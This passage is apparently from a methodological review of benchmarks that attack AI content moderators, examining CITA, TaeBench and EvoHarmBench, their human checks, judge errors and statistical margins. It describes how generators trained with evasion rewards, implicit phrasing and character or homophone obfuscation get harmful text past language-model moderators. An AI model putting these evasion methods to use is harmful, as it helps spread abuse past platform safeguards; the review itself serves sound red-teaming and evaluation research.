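The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the score runs from 0 (no gap) to 2.

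ImpScore is a model that scores how implicit a sentence is. It learned from 56,290 implicit sentences, each paired with an explicit sentence of similar meaning and another of different meaning. Training pushed the model to score the implicit sentence at least 0.5 higher than either explicit one. On held-out pairs, it ranked the implicit sentence higher more than 95% of the time. In a separate study with new sentences, its scores correlated positively with people's judgements. GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's moderation service were all worse at detecting hate speech that had higher scores.

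Researchers can apply a fixed score like ImpScore to different test sets without recruiting a new panel each time. But ImpScore isn't given the writer's intent, and it learned from existing datasets which sentences tend to count as implicit, so its scores still depend on the people who built those datasets. The implicit sentences in its training data averaged 110 characters and the explicit ones 67, and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the explicit ones, so the score may partly reflect length or GPT-3.5's style.

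ImpScore also scores each sentence without its context, although Wang and colleagues say that readers infer the intended meaning from context and usage. The sentence about concentration would get the same score in a noisy library as in a doctor's surgery.

### Harm that some readers miss

The more a text leaves readers to infer, the less likely they are to agree on its meaning. Someone who misses the sarcasm in an insult may read it as praise. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) lists sarcasm as a source of ambiguity in hate speech labels, along with phrases that are acceptable in some groups and offensive in others.

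If no reader notices an implied insult, a moderator that allows it has made no mistake. So some of the texts that are hardest for a moderator will also have the least certain labels.

This need not always happen, because some sarcasm is obvious to almost everyone. Kang and colleagues' annotators rated CITA's second-stage texts both more implicit and more harmful than the first-stage texts.

### How far CITA's annotators agreed

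Three annotators with backgrounds in Chinese linguistics rated texts from each of CITA's stages on five-point scales for harmfulness, implicitness, naturalness and evasiveness (how likely a text seemed to get past automatic moderation). Average implicitness rose from 3.47 after the first stage to 4.00 after the second. Harmfulness reached 4.15 after the second stage and then fell to 3.97 after obfuscation, which also made the texts less natural.

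The annotators' average rating of 3.97 means that they found the finished texts clearly harmful on average, but they could still have found some of them barely harmful. Kang and colleagues do not say how many texts the annotators rated.

Alpha was 0.783 for harmfulness, 0.808 for implicitness, 0.813 for naturalness and 0.833 for evasiveness. The harmfulness figure is far higher than those in the other studies of harm. The table's DICES figure comes from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025).

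| Raters | What they judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Members of targeted groups (Chance and colleagues) | Posts with reclaimed slurs | 0.06–0.21 |
| US crowd (Aroyo and colleagues) | Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.24 |
| Group members and outsiders (Suvarna and colleagues) | Toxicity of generated statements | 0.30–0.47 |
| Three people with linguistics backgrounds (Kang and colleagues) | Harmfulness of generated replies | 0.783 |

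The material differs as much as the raters do, so the table cannot show why CITA's figure is higher. The annotators' shared background and written definitions probably helped, since detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The high alpha means that three similar people applied the definitions in much the same way, but the targets of the remarks, other users or a platform's own reviewers might not agree with them. Alpha would still be high if all three overlooked the same thing or took offence too easily.

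Kang and colleagues could test this without generating new texts. They could give the same texts to a varied group of Chinese social media users, and to professional moderators who apply a platform's policy, and see how many of the harmfulness ratings stay the same.

### Different evidence for people and machines

Kang and colleagues told CITA's annotators to consider the preceding discussion when judging harmfulness and implicitness, but the moderators never received that discussion. The ratings therefore take a reply's context into account, while the attack success rate does not.

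ModelCitizens provides evidence that this difference can change labels. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write a comment to go before each ToxiGen statement and another to go after it, in a harmful and a harmless version, and then had people rate the statements again. With the added context, statements about Muslims, women and Black people tended to change from harmless to toxic, while those about the other groups tended to change from toxic to harmless.

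If a reply is recognizable as an insult only when read with the discussion, "safe" may be a reasonable label for the reply alone. The fault is then in the system, for not showing the moderator the discussion. Testers could separate these failures from the moderator's own mistakes by having a second group of annotators judge the replies without the discussion. The moderator can fairly be expected to catch the replies that both groups find harmful.

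The evasiveness ratings have a different weakness, because they are people's guesses about what software will miss. Alpha was higher for these guesses than for any other judgement, but people can share a mistaken belief. The paper's figures allow a rough check of the guesses. Alongside the three stages, Kang and colleagues tested a version of the second stage that did not reward evasion. The miss rates below are averages for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8B.

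| Texts | Evasiveness rating | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 3.03 | 47.9% |
| Second stage, without the reward for evasion | 3.34 | 53.1% |
| Second stage, full version | 3.77 | 59.1% |
| After obfuscation | 4.05 | 61.1% |

The ratings put the four sets in the right order, so the annotators' guesses had some value. But the annotators seem to have overestimated the effect of obfuscation. It raised their rating by 0.28 and the miss rate by only 2 points, whereas adding the reward for evasion raised the rating by 0.43 and the miss rate by 6. The definition of evasiveness may be partly responsible, because it required annotators to consider whether a text used obfuscated expressions. A text with an emoji in place of a word could score higher even if it misled no moderator. Four averages can't show whether the annotators could have predicted which individual texts would pass.

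The same experiment suggests that something besides implicitness also helps a text get past a moderator. Annotators rated the second-stage texts almost equally implicit with the reward for evasion (4.00) and without it (3.92), but moderators missed 6 percentage points more of the texts produced with the reward. Training against a moderator apparently changed the texts in some way that the annotators did not perceive as greater implicitness.

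### Which rule would the text break?

In CITA's comment-section example, someone keeps finding fault and contradicting others. The reply says he is not discussing the issue but showing everyone "what ineffective speech looks like". The remark is derogatory, and Kang and colleagues' definition of harmfulness includes derogation.

It is less clear which platform rule the remark would break. It mentions no protected characteristic, so a hate speech rule would not apply. A harassment rule might cover it as part of a sustained campaign against one person, but probably not as a single remark. A forum with a strict civility rule could remove it, though even there the writer could defend it as fair criticism of someone who does nothing but contradict people.

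Kang and colleagues trained their moderator on CITA's texts, with instructions to label a text unsafe if it contained, for example, an insult or malicious ridicule, and safe if it was harmless or "semantically unclear". A reader who has the discussion could plausibly call the remark "malicious ridicule", but a reader who doesn't have it won't know who "he" is or what he has done, and could plausibly call the remark "semantically unclear".

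Another of the paper's examples is more doubtful. In a discussion of whether female graduates in China have faced discrimination when looking for work, the second-stage reply is that an employer hired only one female student and picked the most beautiful. Kang and colleagues present this as implicit gender bias, but the writer could just as well be complaining about the employer. In that case the reply answers the question with evidence of discrimination, and a moderator that removed it would silence the complaint.

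*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually do not record which guideline led them to a label. It cites one project on antisemitism that required annotators to name the guideline for each text. If testers recorded this for generated texts, a platform could discard the texts that break none of its own rules and recalculate the attack success rate from the rest.

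## Whether the generated text is still harmful

Even when everyone applies the same standard of harm, rewriting a harmful text can make it harmless. Counting that text as a successful attack inflates the success rate.

### Why evasion alone rewards harmless text

A generator trained only on a moderator's labels gets the same reward whether the moderator missed an insult or correctly passed a harmless remark.

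Suppose a generator writes ten replies to a discussion, six hostile and four harmless. The moderator passes two of the hostile replies and all four harmless ones. Training then makes replies like those six more likely, and since four of them are harmless, the next batch will contain a larger share of harmless replies. Harmless replies pass almost every time, while hostile ones pass only sometimes, so over many rounds the generator drifts towards text with nothing harmful to detect. Training reinforces meaningless text just as much if the moderator labels it safe.

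CITA's generator was especially prone to drifting into harmless text. After its first training stage, before any reinforcement learning, people judged only 725 of its 1,361 replies (53.3%) toxic.

### CITA with parts of its reward removed

Kang and colleagues compared three versions of the second stage, one rewarding only evasion, one only quality, and one both. The miss rates in the table are averages for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8B.

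| Reward | Replies judged toxic by people | Miss rate on those replies | Miss rate if every reply counted as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 53.3% | 47.9% | about 72% |
| Evasion only | 9.60% | not reported | at least 90% |
| Quality only | 52.75% | 53.11% | about 75% |
| Both | 77.51% | 59.07% | about 68% |

The last column shows roughly what a test without a validity check would have reported, calculated from the paper's figures and assuming that the moderators pass every harmless reply. Such a test would have ranked the evasion-only version first and the full version last, although the full version had the highest reported miss rate on replies that were actually toxic.

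When a model was trained with the evasion reward alone, fewer than one in ten of its replies were toxic. Kang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training produces abnormal, irrelevant or nearly meaningless replies. They did not calculate a miss rate from the few toxic replies.

With the quality reward alone, the share of toxic replies stayed about the same as after the first stage. Adding the evasion reward raised it by almost 25 percentage points, even though the evasion reward alone had nearly eliminated toxic replies. Kang and colleagues call the two rewards complementary but do not explain this rise. They report only one result for each version, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

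Even with both rewards, 22.5% of the replies were not toxic. One reason may be that CITA adds its two rewards rather than multiplying them the way EvoHarmBench does. With equal weights, a harmless reply that gets past the stand-in moderator would outscore a skilful insult that it catches.

The paper is also inconsistent about the quality score that harmless text can earn. In the main text, the score adds credit for each of four properties, and a harmless reply can easily have two of them, natural language and a lack of offensive wording. But the grading model's instructions assign the lowest score to any harmless reply.

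### Who decided which replies counted

Kang and colleagues describe their validity check in two ways. Their definition of the attack success rate refers to an "independent toxicity judge" that played no part in the reward, which sounds like another model, but they say in their description of the procedure that they verified the texts manually after each stage.

People appear to have decided which replies counted as toxic. In the comparison of rewards, human annotators verified 77.51% of the full version's replies as toxic. That share of 1,361 is 1,055, the denominator the paper gives for the second stage. A model may have screened the replies first, but the paper mentions no such step.

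Human verification is a strength of the study, since a model might have missed the same insults as the moderators. But Kang and colleagues do not say how many people made these yes-or-no decisions or how often they agreed; the paper's high agreement figures are for the five-point ratings. Kang and colleagues also do not give the size of the final, obfuscated set. With four variants of each of the 1,055 replies, it could contain up to 4,220 texts, depending on how many the check rejected.

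Obfuscated texts need their own check, as a published example shows. In one variant of the reply about an employer who hired only the most beautiful female student, a similar-sounding surname replaces the character for "female", so the paper's own translation refers to "a student surnamed Lü". Readers who recognise the substitution can recover the original meaning, but others will miss both the reference to gender and the bias the reply was meant to imply.

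### Earlier checks of word-substitution attacks

The same problem affected attacks that did not use a language model to write whole texts. Many of them replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label, and rely on automatic similarity scores to preserve the meaning.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether they agreed that two such attacks had preserved the meaning of reviews. The researchers thought earlier studies were wrong to ask whether sentences were "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the researchers' minimum of 4 for an acceptable change.

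In one example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and a human reader might well have done the same.

Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler, and they added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Not all of this drop came from removing invalid texts, because strict thresholds also rule out some substitutions that people would accept. The old, lenient thresholds had also affected comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's creators had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, GeneticAttack's search method was more successful.

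Later studies differ on how often these attacks change a text's meaning, partly because their participants answered different questions. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers generally disagreed that the new words preserved the meaning. This held for every attack tested, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged only whether each text was positive or negative. Among 100 successful attacks, 71% of the vulnerable texts kept the same sentiment after the substitution, compared with 85% of the original texts. The 85% serves as a baseline because ordinary substitutions, or inconsistent annotators, changed the answer for the other 15%.

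Moderation tests resemble the second kind of study, because a text's meaning can change while the text remains harmful. When an insult to someone's intelligence becomes an insult to their honesty, its meaning has changed, but a platform that bans insults would still want to catch it. Figures for lost meaning therefore probably overstate how often texts stop being harmful.

### What TaeBench filtered out

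Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025), in *TaeBench*, directly measured the loss of harm in altered text. The Amazon team took toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and Twitter and ran 25 versions of older attacks that alter words or characters. It collected 936,742 altered texts that had fooled at least one of three classifiers trained for the purpose.

Some of the altered texts were plainly no longer toxic. "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" became "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" A classifier would be right to label the new version harmless.

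Zhu and colleagues filtered the texts in four steps. They removed exact duplicates, then texts with poor grammar, then texts that a classifier labeled unnatural. Finally, they kept a text only if Mistral 7B, a general language model, and a RoBERTa classifier both labeled it toxic. The RoBERTa classifier had been trained on ToxiGen, and they trained it further on human labels of their own. After each step, people checked a random sample of 200 texts.

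| After this step | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28% of the texts remained, but more than two-thirds of those removed were duplicates, so removal does not mean a text was harmless. People judged about 88% of the texts toxic before the final step. Their definition of toxic was broad, covering sexual material, propaganda and anything that may cause psychological distress, so a platform with narrower rules might have found fewer violations.

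The final step improved the set, but it removed about 137,000 texts, of which roughly 104,000 were toxic, based on the human samples. The samples are small, so this estimate is rough, but the judges evidently discarded far more toxic texts than harmless ones. Part of the reason may be that Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral about rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, while the people applied a much broader definition.

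A text also had to convince both judges, so one that escaped either of them disappeared from the set. Other moderators would probably have found many of those texts difficult too. If so, the filter made the test easier as well as cleaner, and both effects would lower the attack success rate. Zhu and colleagues report no success rate for the unfiltered texts, so the size of any drop is unknown. They do compare the filtered texts with the original comments:

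| Moderator | Wikipedia: original | Wikipedia: filtered | Twitter: original | Twitter: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5-turbo | not reported | 8.9% | not reported | 7.3% |

The miss rate rose in five of the six comparisons. The exception was OpenAI's service, which missed slightly fewer of the altered Wikipedia comments than of the originals. The filter may explain this. The original comments did not go through it, so they could include both harmless comments mislabelled as toxic and toxic ones that the two judges would have missed.

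The harmless texts left after filtering most affect the measured miss rates of the best moderators. If 5.8% of the filtered Wikipedia set is harmless, as the human sample suggests, and Llama Guard passes all of those texts, its true miss rate is 75.8% instead of 77.2%. Under the same assumptions, the rate for NeMo Guardrails falls from 8.9% to 3.3%. That is an extreme case, since NeMo Guardrails often blocks harmless text. It flagged 60.3% of a separate set of 1,575 harmless comments that the researchers had altered to look toxic. If it blocked all the harmless texts in the main set, its true miss rate would be 9.5%. Because its miss rate is so low, the test can do little more than place the true figure between 3.3% and 9.5%.

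Filtering the texts made little difference when they were used for training. Zhu and colleagues trained two classifiers on filtered texts and, separately, on the same number of unfiltered texts, then tested them on filtered ones. DistilBERT, a small language model, missed 75.0% of the test texts before this training, 16.6% after training on unfiltered texts, and 14.6% after training on filtered ones. Detoxify did slightly better after training on unfiltered texts. Some wrong labels that would distort a test apparently do little harm in training.

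Zhu and colleagues also cite Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) and Chiang and Lee (2022), who found that word-substitution attacks produce many invalid, ungrammatical replacements.

### When a model makes the check

People can check a few thousand texts, but larger tests usually rely on an automatic judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its errors on a measured success rate:

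expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In the paper's example, attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The error rates below follow from these figures and the measured success rates given in the paper, 0.46 and 0.60.

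| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For System B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60. System B looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its outputs harmful.

Testers who know the error rates can work backwards:

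true rate = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.50. The correction works poorly when TPR and FPR are close, because a small error in any of the figures then causes a large error in the result.

Unequal error rates can have several causes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own output, and that measured success rates fall as replies get longer, perhaps because the judge's errors change with length. Self-preference is a particular concern in moderation tests where the same model rewrites and judges the texts.

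The formula needs some adapting for tests like CITA, which count only texts judged harmful, because the judge's errors change the denominator as well as the number of successes. In the invented test from earlier, the moderator passes 240 harmful texts and 400 harmless ones and blocks 360 harmful ones, so the true rate is 40%. If the judge recognised 90% of the harmful texts and mistook 10% of the harmless ones for harmful, the measured rate would be 256 out of 580, or 44%.

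Now suppose the judge tends to miss the same texts as the moderator. It recognises 95% of the harmful texts that the moderator blocked but only 60% of those that it passed, and it still wrongly labels 10% of the harmless ones as harmful. The measured rate falls to 184 out of 526, or 35%, because the judge removes 40% of the moderator's real failures from the test.

TaeBench provides some evidence that ordinary classifiers judge adversarial text poorly. Its RoBERTa judge detected only 56% of the toxic texts in a held-out sample of altered comments before the extra training on human labels, and 93% afterwards. The judge's F1 score, which combines this share with the share of its "toxic" verdicts that are correct, rose from 71% to 94%.

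A validity check is mainly meant to find the harmless texts, but when most of the texts are harmful, a judge can get a high F1 score without finding them. If 88.5% of the held-out texts were toxic, as in the raw set, a judge that called everything toxic would get an F1 score of about 94%, roughly the same as the trained judge's. Other figures, including an AUC of 82%, show that the trained judge can tell toxic and harmless texts apart to some extent.

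### EvoHarmBench's judge compared with people

In EvoHarmBench, the same model rewrites the texts and judges them. Its scores steer the search for better rewriting strategies, so the search can favour texts that the judge overrates. Jian and colleagues sensibly tested the judge on the final texts, after any such effect had occurred.

The planned sample was 260 texts that the judge had scored at or above the cut-off for harmful and 260 below it, drawn equally from all thirteen moderators. Two people labelled whether each text still conveyed the original harmful intent, and a supervisor made the final decision. The analysis included only the 438 texts that the moderators had passed.

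| Judge's score | People: harmful | People: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 228 | 44 | 272 |
| Low | 128 | 38 | 166 |
| Total | 356 | 82 | 438 |

(The table has 272 high-scoring texts, 12 more than the sampling plan allows, and the paper does not explain why.)

People agreed with 228 of the judge's 272 "harmful" verdicts, a precision of 83.8%. The judge flagged 228 of the 356 texts that people called harmful, a recall of 64.0%. Its overall accuracy was 60.7%. Jian and colleagues point out that always answering "harmful" would have been right 81.3% of the time, and conclude that the score cannot replace human judgement.

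People judged 77.1% of the low-scoring texts harmful, only 6.7 percentage points less than for the high-scoring texts. If the score were unrelated to human judgement, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about one sample in twelve. The judge may well detect some difference in harmfulness, but this check is weak evidence that it does.

The recall and accuracy figures also depend on how the researchers chose the sample. They took equal numbers of low-scoring and high-scoring texts, although high-scoring texts are much more common in the results. In a sample with the natural proportions, the judge would find a larger share of the harmful texts. The figures of 83.8% and 77.1% do not depend on these proportions, because each describes a single group.

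### Is the reported rate a lower bound?

Jian and colleagues interpret their success rate as a lower bound on what people would find. In the sample, the judge underrated 128 harmful texts and overrated 44 harmless ones, so its mistakes seem to make the rate too low. But the equal sampling exaggerates the number of underrated texts.

The paper's counts allow a more direct test, although the calculation that follows is not in the paper. The average reported rate for the seven large models was 80.3%. Out of every 100 rewritten texts, then, about 80.3 passed the moderator and got a high score. If people would call 83.8% of these harmful, they account for 67.3 texts. For the true figure to reach 80.3, the other 13 have to come from texts that passed with a low score. Since people would call 77.1% of those harmful, about 17 are needed:

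(80.3 − 67.3) ÷ 0.771 ≈ 17

The remaining 19.7 texts include every text that the moderator blocked. The claim therefore holds only if about 17 of them passed, which would mean about 97% of all the rewritten texts passed. Jian and colleagues do not report the overall share that passed. In their human check, 438 of the 520 sampled texts had passed, but they chose those texts by score, so the sample cannot be used to estimate the overall share.

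The table gives the range of rates that people might have found. The lower figure is the rate if moderators blocked all the remaining texts, and the higher figure is the rate if they passed them all with low scores.

| Moderator | Reported rate | Possible rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 61.3%–82.0% |
| Average of seven large models | 80.3% | 67.3%–82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 82.8% | 69.4%–82.7% |
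| GLM 5.1 | 88.8% | 74.4%–83.1% |

At these agreement rates, no reported rate above about 82.7% can be a lower bound, even if the moderator passed every text. Four of the seven large models exceed that limit, though Qwen 3.6 Plus does so only negligibly. All three small models also exceed it, both before and after their extra training. The reported rates for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be lower bounds, but only if a little over half of the remaining texts passed with low scores.

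The calculation assumes that the sampled texts are typical of their score group and that the same agreement rates apply to every moderator. Either assumption could be wrong. The sample pools thirteen moderators and has only about 20 high-scoring texts for each, too few to estimate separate rates. The agreement rates are also subject to sampling error. If both were at the upper end of their 95% margins of error, the limit would rise to about 87.6%. The claim would then hold for Qwen 3.6 Plus, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but still not for GLM 5.1.

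The human labels may also overcount harmful text. Like the automatic judge, the annotators had to know what each original text meant, so they may have recognised harm that a reader on the platform would miss.

Even the lowest figure for the seven-model average, 67.3%, is far above the direct miss rate of 38.4%, so the finding that rewriting defeats many moderation decisions still holds. The exact rate is much less certain. Jian and colleagues could narrow the range for the average by publishing the share of rewritten texts that each moderator passed, which their test must already have recorded.

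## What the success rate owes to the set-up of the test

An attack success rate does not measure the effect of the attack, even when every counted text is harmful, because the moderator might have missed the same kind of harm in ordinary posts. The rate also depends on which texts go into the fraction, which model wrote them, and what the testers told the moderator to do.

### What the moderators missed already

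Kang and colleagues tested their seven moderators on toxic posts from five public datasets as well as on CITA's replies. For the dataset posts, which had not been rewritten for the test, the average miss rate ranged from 52.14% to 59.57% across the datasets, with a mean of 54.35%. The miss rate for CITA's finished texts was 69.48%, about 15 points higher than that mean. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

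| Moderator | Public posts missed | CITA texts missed | Rise in points | Fall in the share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 82.7% | 91.2% | 8.5 | 49% |
| Tencent | 80.5% | 91.8% | 11.2 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.6% | 78.7% | 21.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.8% | 68.8% | 16.0 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 67.8% | 20.0 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.0 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.4% | 41.6% | 14.2 | 20% |

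Tencent and Baidu missed the most public posts, so their miss rates had the least room to rise. CITA raised Gemini's miss rate by the most percentage points, but Tencent's detection rate fell the most relative to the share it had caught before. The moderators rank in the same order on both sets of texts, except that Tencent and Baidu trade places.

The 15-point rise is a rough estimate of the attack's effect, because it compares different texts. CITA's texts are replies to a discussion that the moderator never receives, whereas most of the public posts were standalone. Some of the rise may therefore come from the missing discussion. The rise could also understate the attack's effect if a dataset's annotators labelled harmless posts as toxic, because a moderator that correctly passed those posts would add to the baseline miss rate.

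The choice of dataset also matters. CITA's average is 9.9 points above that for SCCD, the hardest public dataset, and 17.3 above that for SWSR, the easiest. For Gemini alone, the rise is 10 points over COLD and 35 over CNTP. (CNTP is an odd baseline for a test of obfuscation, since it includes toxic posts with altered characters.)

Each of Kang and colleagues' 1,361 test discussions was written to fit a toxic seed post. They could have made a closer comparison by submitting those posts to the same moderators, although a reply and its seed post would share a topic but might not make the same insult. EvoHarmBench avoids this difficulty because its generator rewrites the same posts used to measure the direct miss rate, so its 42-point rise cannot come from one collection being harder than another.

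Even a matched baseline depends on how the testers chose the seeds. EvoHarmBench started from posts that had escaped a platform's moderation, while HateBench started from posts that all three of its detectors had caught. When seeds are chosen because detectors catch them, the success rate starts near zero and has the most room to rise, so the increases in these two tests are not comparable.

### Missed texts per discussion

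CITA's success rate excludes harmless replies from the denominator. This is appropriate for measuring the moderator, but the rate does not show any change in how often the generator produces harmful replies.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions | 1,361 | 1,361 |
| Toxic replies | 725 | 1,055 |
| Average attack success rate | 59.51% | 68.36% |
| Missed toxic replies per 100 discussions | 31.7 | 53.0 |

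The last row, which is not in the paper, shows missed toxic replies per discussion, calculated by multiplying the toxic replies by the success rate and dividing by the number of discussions. The success rate rose by 8.85 points, about 15% of its earlier value, while missed toxic replies per discussion rose by 67%. Most of that growth came from the generator writing 46% more toxic replies, and less from the replies being harder to catch.

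A platform choosing a moderator needs the success rate, while someone estimating how much abuse a generator could get onto the platform needs the number of missed toxic replies per discussion. The reward for evasion seems to have had a larger effect on the second measure. Across the three moderators in that comparison, adding the reward raised the success rate from 53.1% to 59.1% and missed toxic replies per 100 discussions from 28 to 46.

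EvoHarmBench's average of 80.3% includes harmless rewrites in the denominator, as does the last row of the table, so it is not comparable with CITA's 69.48%.

### Four variants of one reply

Kang and colleagues count every obfuscated variant they keep as a separate sample, but these variants, up to 4,220 from 1,055 replies, are not independent tests. One variant of the reply about "ineffective speech" only changes some simplified characters to traditional ones. A moderator that lets the original through will probably let this variant through too, so the second result adds little information.

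Survey researchers adjust for such groups with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of texts in a group, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical results. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the number of independent texts that would give as much information. The table applies this to GPT-5.4's rate of 68.77%, assuming that all 4,220 variants stayed in the test.

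| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent texts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,220 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1,688 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 1,241 | ±2.6 points |
| 1 | 4 | 1,055 | ±2.8 points |

If the variants of a reply always pass or fail together, treating them as independent halves the margin of error.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error changes when related questions are grouped in ordinary tests of language models. One test has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations raised it to 1.62. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The standard error tripled in a reading test with many questions per passage but rose by only 10% in another, so testers have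 to measure the dependence in their own data. They can do this by resampling whole groups instead of single texts, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. For CITA, that would mean drawing replies at random together with all their variants.

The same dependence can make a comparison more precise. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Kang and colleagues could do this for obfuscation by subtracting each original reply's result from the average result for its variants, then calculating the margin of error from the 1,055 differences. The paper gives no margin of error for the 1.12-point rise after obfuscation, so readers cannot tell whether it could be due to chance.

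EvoHarmBench has larger groups, with 5,002 posts in 229 clusters of about 22 each. All rewrites in a cluster use the same strategy. If ρ were 0.3, the margin of error for GPT-5.5 would grow from ±1.2 points to ±3.3. The gap of almost 10 points between the top three moderators and the rest would still be clear, but the 2.6-point gap between Qwen and Kimi might not be.

The clusters are not fully independent. Jian and colleagues divided three broad groups of abusive posts into 42 clusters. Four of the ten most vulnerable clusters overall come from one group, labelled "health supplement reviews", with success rates between 86.3% and 88.0%. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for this need about 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against standard confidence intervals for small, clustered test sets. Three groups are far too few to support a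 margin of error for abuse in general.

EvoHarmBench's repeated runs all used the same 20 clusters, so the small variation between them doesn't show how much the success rate depends on the choice of clusters. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's three results on those clusters were between 81.5% and 83.0%, but it scored 90.6% on all 229. The choice of clusters changed the rate by about 8 points, more than the 1.5-point range between repeated runs.

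### The model that runs the loop

Jian and colleagues also kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator and changed the model that runs the loop. The success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9% or 12.29%, depending on the replacement.

| Category | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 94.3% | 51.3% | 14.39% |
| Advertising outside contacts | 81.6% | 35.1% | 10.10% |
| Spam | 72.4% | 53.8% | 27.13% |
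| Gambling and fraud | 71.2% | 35.3% | 7.10% |
| Abuse | 48.3% | 24.0% | 1.19% |
| Overall | 73.0% | 39.9% | 12.29% |

GPT-5.5 did badly mainly because it would not do the job. For 79.49% of requests it refused, gave a warning, or rewrote the post so that it obeyed the rules. It succeeded on 12.29% of all posts, which is about 60% of the requests that remained. (Those may have been the milder ones.)

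Gemini missed 37.1% of the same posts in their original form. Rewriting them with GPT-5.5's loop lowered that rate by 25 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's loop raised it by barely 3. A person who found that rewriting made a post easier to catch would post the original. Testers could allow for this by including the unchanged post among the generator's options.

Part of the difference may come from the judge, because Jian and colleagues changed it along with the generator. A stricter judge would lower the rate even if the texts were just as good. They could separate the two effects by having one model judge the output of all three loops.

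Jian and colleagues defend using a single generator in their main test as a way to compare moderators under the same conditions. That is reasonable, and they say readers should interpret the results with this set-up in mind. But they varied the generator only for Gemini, so nobody knows whether another generator would put the seven moderators in the same order. The ranking of categories does partly change with the generator. Abuse has the lowest rate with all three generators, but pornography has the highest only with DeepSeek, while spam has the highest with the other two.

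CITA shows a similar dependence on the model that alters the spelling. Kang and colleagues trained four small models to do this and compared them with the same model before training. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen3-8B, the miss rate was 59.07% for the unaltered replies, 61.06% with the trained models and 45.35% with the untrained one. A tester who had only the untrained model might have concluded that obfuscation helps moderators. Kang and colleagues suggest that the untrained model applied the changes inconsistently or altered the meaning.

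The success rate depends on the attacking model's capability as well as its willingness. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) studied more than 600 pairings of attacker and target in jailbreak tests. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. GPT-5.5's result shows that even a capable model is of little use as a generator if it refuses.

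How readily a model produces hateful text can also change after a test is published. When Becker and colleagues repeated HateBench's procedure for generating hateful texts, GPT-4 produced none, compared with 312 in the original study, and GPT-3.5's total fell from 1,079 to 455. The four open models from the original study all produced more than before. The counts are not exactly comparable, because a model did most of the labelling in the repeat. A later team that follows the same steps therefore gets a test set written by a different mix of models.

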